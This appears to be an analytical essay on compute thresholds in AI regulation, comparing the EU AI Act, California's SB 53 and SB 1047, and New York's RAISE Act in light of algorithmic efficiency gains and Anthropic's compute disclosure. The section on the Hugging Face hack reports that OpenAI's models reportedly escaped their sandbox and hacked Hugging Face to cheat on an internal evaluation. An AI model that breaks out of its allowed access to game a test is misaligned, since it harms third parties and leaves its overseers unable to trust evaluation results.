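Improvement in algorithms is the older and steadier reason for the link between training compute and capability to weaken. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives a factor between 1.8 and 5.3.

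If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The compute needed drops below an American-style threshold of 10^26 almost immediately, and below the EU's threshold of 10^25 a little more than two years after developers first reach that ability. With Ho and colleagues' range of estimates, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 could take from 17 months to almost four years.

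The compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling gradually, in Heim and Koessler's sense. Between 2018 and 2024, developers increased the training compute of notable models four- to fivefold a year, so they were using the compute they saved for larger runs. As long as they do that, a fixed threshold will still cover the leading models and miss only those that reach the same abilities later with less compute. Missing those later models is a serious failure, though, if a known level of ability is dangerous in anyone's hands.

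More recent evidence weighs against the expectation of gradual change. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributes to reasoning models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) then found a sharp break in OpenAI's data on 13 models. Pre-training loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

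Larger training runs can make loss fall faster, as can better methods, so the gain in efficiency can't be worked out from the loss curve alone. With the first reasoning models, capability rose while loss stayed flat. In 2026 loss fell much faster than capability rose, and capability didn't accelerate to match. The relationship between loss and capability, the middle link in Heim and Koessler's chain, therefore changed twice within about two years of their paper.

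### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most direct evidence on 4 December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less compute than that. He said outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that much recent progress came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

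If this is right, a filter at 10^26 would have missed models it was meant to catch. McCandlish had no obvious reason to understate the figures, since he was arguing for rules that would cover more of his own company's models. But he didn't give a total for any single model or explain how the compute was counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that he later clarified that the figure includes post-training. It is still unclear whether it includes compute used to generate synthetic data that was then discarded, which the Commission's method would count. It also matters how many of the models learned from a larger one, because the Commission lets companies leave out the larger model's training compute.

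"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did take more than 10^26, and puts Fable 5.0 at about 3 × 10^26. He guesses that methods new in 2026 are worth about three times the compute, so an equally good model would need only about 10^26. If his guesses are right, a 10^26 threshold would have caught Anthropic's very best model and missed several just behind it. The threshold would still have failed, but less badly than the headline suggests.

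The disclosure also makes outside estimates look less reliable. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 for the earlier Opus 4 models, partly by working back from prices, and now thinks they may have taken about a quarter of that. Outsiders use similar reasoning about chips and costs for other developers. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is several times 10^26, so xAI may use more compute than Anthropic for a comparable result. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he can't see their figures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. If other companies are as efficient as Anthropic, or become so, that number may be much too high, and the models that stay below 10^26 won't necessarily be weak.

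Efficiency differences this large would also complicate enforcement. The 2025 study suggests that regulators look for hidden training by investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. Anthropic's models would presumably be among the first suspected, and an investigator would need access to the company's training records to determine whether it had trained them efficiently or underreported its compute.

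## Where the line is set and who moves it

A regulator who uses compute as a filter can mistakenly cover models that turn out to be harmless (over-inclusion) or leave out dangerous ones (under-inclusion). Lowering the threshold reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion. McCandlish's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP is evidence of under-inclusion, at least in the American laws that use that threshold.

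### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler described three places to set a threshold relative to the largest models, which by mid-2024 had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train. A threshold of 10^26, above the frontier, would apply only to the next generation of models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, and might miss risky models that already existed. A threshold of 10^25, at the frontier, would let governments check companies' assurances that their current models were safe. A threshold of 10^24, below the frontier, would give the widest margin of safety but would also cover many harmless models. Biden's executive order used 10^26, and the EU used 10^25.

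Heim and Koessler also suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, as a buffer against future improvements in post-training. The gains from reasoning models soon exceeded what Heim and Koessler expected, but the buffer was still good advice, because it would have lowered a threshold of 10^26 to 10^25 and covered any Anthropic model between the two.

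### The updating dilemma

A fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability each year. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that first takes 10^26 operations to train takes about 10^25 two years later. The threshold would have to fall just as fast to stay at the same level of ability. But a training run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth as much as one of 10^26, so many more developers can afford it. If the threshold keeps falling, it will eventually apply to start-ups and universities, and the regulator will have to supervise them. Better algorithms are therefore a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it, which Heim and Koessler call a regulatory dilemma.

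Cheaper chips let more developers train a model with 10^25 operations, though they don't change what such a model can do. Raising the threshold would exempt those developers, but it would also mean accepting more risk. If society gets better at defending itself, a given ability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold can fall more slowly than algorithms improve, or even rise. Because all of this can change, Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to review thresholds at least every couple of months.

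The dilemma arises from using one threshold both to identify dangerous models and to exempt developers who can't afford to comply. If a separate test of developer size exempted small firms, regulators could lower the compute threshold without bringing those firms in.

### How many models will cross

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning tried to forecast the regulators' workload. They first projected the total compute the world would use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in Epoch AI's data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used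 90% of all training compute. Finally, they drew models at random from each size band until they had used up that band's compute.

Their median forecast was that 165 models would have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), and 81 would have passed 10^26 (45 to 148). They also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run and includes every model within a factor of ten of it. That would cover a median of only 14 to 16 models a year (90% interval 6 to 35).

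The difference follows from how compute is divided among models of different sizes. A band of models ten times larger gets roughly ten times the compute, so each band holds about the same number of models, around 15 a year. A moving threshold always covers one band, while a fixed threshold covers more bands as the largest runs grow. If those runs grow fourfold a year, or about 0.6 of a band, each year brings roughly nine more new models above a fixed threshold than the year before.

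When Kumar and Manning wrote, about 30 publicly available models were thought to exceed 10^25, and two to exceed 10^26. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts still put only a few models above 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and it expected other major laboratories to follow soon. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that Anthropic mostly did not. These low counts are compatible with the forecast, because it puts more than half of the crossings in 2027 and 2028. Both the forecast and the counts rely on outside estimates of compute, however, and McCandlish believes outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's.

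The totals also differ from the number of models a regulator would have to deal with. Kumar and Manning point out, for instance, that some models would be released only in China, and that companies that modify someone else's model might also come under the rules.

A moving threshold would suit a small regulator. Fifteen models a year is manageable even for the EU's 36-person evaluation unit, and it fits the 10 to 20 models that Heim and his co-authors wanted to find in 2025. But developers could no longer be sure in advance whether the rules applied to them. If the largest run to date took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and a model trained with 10^26 would be covered. If a rival then trained a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26 and the 10^26 model would no longer be covered, though it would be as dangerous as before. Companies also keep the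 size of their largest runs secret, so somebody would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish the result.

### Who can change the number

Legislators have mostly preferred a fixed number that somebody can change later:

| Measure | Threshold | Who can change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Still 10^25 in July 2026 |
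| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce | Revoked before any change |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, giving better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim and Koessler thought the mention of hardware might be a misunderstanding, since cheaper computing doesn't make a model more dangerous. They also regretted that the article doesn't mention a better understanding of risk or society's defences. The Commission had not used the power by July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

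On Heim and Koessler's reading, it should have raised the threshold by then. The Act is aimed at models that match or exceed "the most advanced" ones. Heim and Koessler argue that legislators would have given a date if they had meant the most advanced models of 2024. The threshold should therefore move with the frontier, which in 2024 seemed to mean raising it. In 2025 Heim and his co-authors recommended a threshold of 10^26.

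The Commission's inaction now looks like the better choice. A threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from most of Anthropic's 2026 models, some of which advanced the frontier, unless the Commission's broader way of counting compute had put them above it. The Commission could still have designated them individually, but it would have had to notice them first. In 2024, the frontiers of ability and compute were close enough for "moving with the frontier" to have one meaning, but by late 2026 they had diverged.

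### The revenue test in the state laws

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a test of the company's size. According to the California Department of Technology, a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish some information about new frontier models. Only large ones have the heavier duties, such as writing and following a published safety framework.

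Legislators added the revenue test to avoid burdening start-ups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They first set it at $100 million. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Another concession removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, according to its text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes and the legislature has to pass a new law to make them, which is far slower than a review every couple of months.

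SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both its compute test and its revenue test. The revenue test therefore exempts small companies, but it can't bring in a rich company whose best model falls just short of 10^26. A Carnegie Endowment analysis pointed out this weakness soon after Newsom signed the law. It noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models, and that better algorithms could bring more capable models below the threshold too.

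The legislature also knew about the gap. It wrote in the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. The version that takes effect in January 2027 uses $500 million in annual revenue instead. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's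 approach for years. Because two other states are copying the design, a threshold that is badly placed in California is likely to be badly placed in all three.

The Department of Technology's first review is therefore important, because in it the department must say whether the definition of a frontier model still fits models "at the frontier" of AI development. The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether they are covered. Those are three of Heim and Koessler's six features, and all three favour compute. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure, but it must also assess recent evidence, so it can take the disclosure into account.

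### What the Hugging Face hack had to do with thresholds

An early test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, Mission Local reported.

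This resulted from the law's definition of a reportable incident, not from its compute threshold. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A compute threshold of 10^25 would have made no difference.

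Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold, so if he is right, the difference in coverage came from the bills' duties.

California's government proposed changes to those duties in November 2026, in a report that Newsom had commissioned from a state agency and outside experts. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing during training and deployment, and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies. If "all" is literal, these standards would need no threshold and would apply to even the smallest start-up.

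Heavier duties make the choice of threshold matter more. Under the current SB 53, a company whose harmless model falls above the threshold has to publish some documents. Under these proposals it would also have to pay for repeated outside testing, and a dangerous model that fell below the threshold would escape much heavier duties. Another of the proposals avoids this problem by regulating an activity. It would let California limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, and the limits could apply however little compute a company used for training. A compute threshold can't detect the kind of AI-driven progress that McCandlish expects.

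### Covering companies instead of models

If compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities, regulators could select companies by revenue or research spending instead. Heim and Koessler rated eleven metrics on their six features but included neither of these.

Revenue does well on most of the features. Accountants already measure it and tax authorities can check it, while no current regime can do the same for compute. Last year's figure is known before training starts. A company could try to move its models into a subsidiary, but SB 53 counts affiliates together. Revenue also directly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. However, it is only weakly linked to risk. A supermarket chain has plenty of revenue and no dangerous models, while a well-funded laboratory may train a very capable model before it sells anything. Because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar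 year, a fast-growing company can be large for months before the law treats it as large.

Research spending is closer to the source of the danger. It includes the staff and experiments behind better algorithms, so a company that uses better algorithms in place of compute still has to pay to develop them, and the spending shows up in its accounts. But a company such as Google would have to separate AI research from its other work, and would have some freedom in deciding what counts. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several signs of a major developer, including more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, 10^26 operations, revenue, valuation and staff numbers. It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do.

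A regulator can't determine from a company's revenue or spending which of its models to test. A large developer may train dozens in a year, most of them small. The regulator still needs a criterion for the models themselves, and a low compute threshold is easy to apply. In late 2026 Anthropic proposed combining developer size with such a threshold, which would cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The table compares this proposal with the alternatives, for companies that have each trained only the model shown. "Large" means more than $500 million in revenue, and I have assumed the same cutoff for every column that uses size.

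| Developer and training compute | EU presumption | SB 53's heavier duties | Large developers from 10^25 | Revenue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large, 3 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large, 10^23 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small, 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
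| Small, 3 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Combining a compute threshold with a test of company size largely resolves the updating dilemma. Legislators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and the size test keeps the number of regulated companies small. David Sacks, the investor President Trump chose to lead White House AI policy, objected to Anthropic's proposal on behalf of smaller firms. A rule limited to large developers would exempt those firms, so his objection has to be about where "large" begins, or about whether legislators would keep the size test after lowering the threshold. The second worry is reasonable, because without the size test a threshold of 10^25 would cover any firm able to spend roughly $10 million on a training run.

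A more serious problem, shown in the bottom two rows of the table, is that a small company with a very capable model escapes the heavier duties under every American option. Better algorithms will make such companies more common. The EU covers them above 10^25 FLOP and can designate them below it. An American legislature could add a similar power to designate the rare small developer whose model matches the best.
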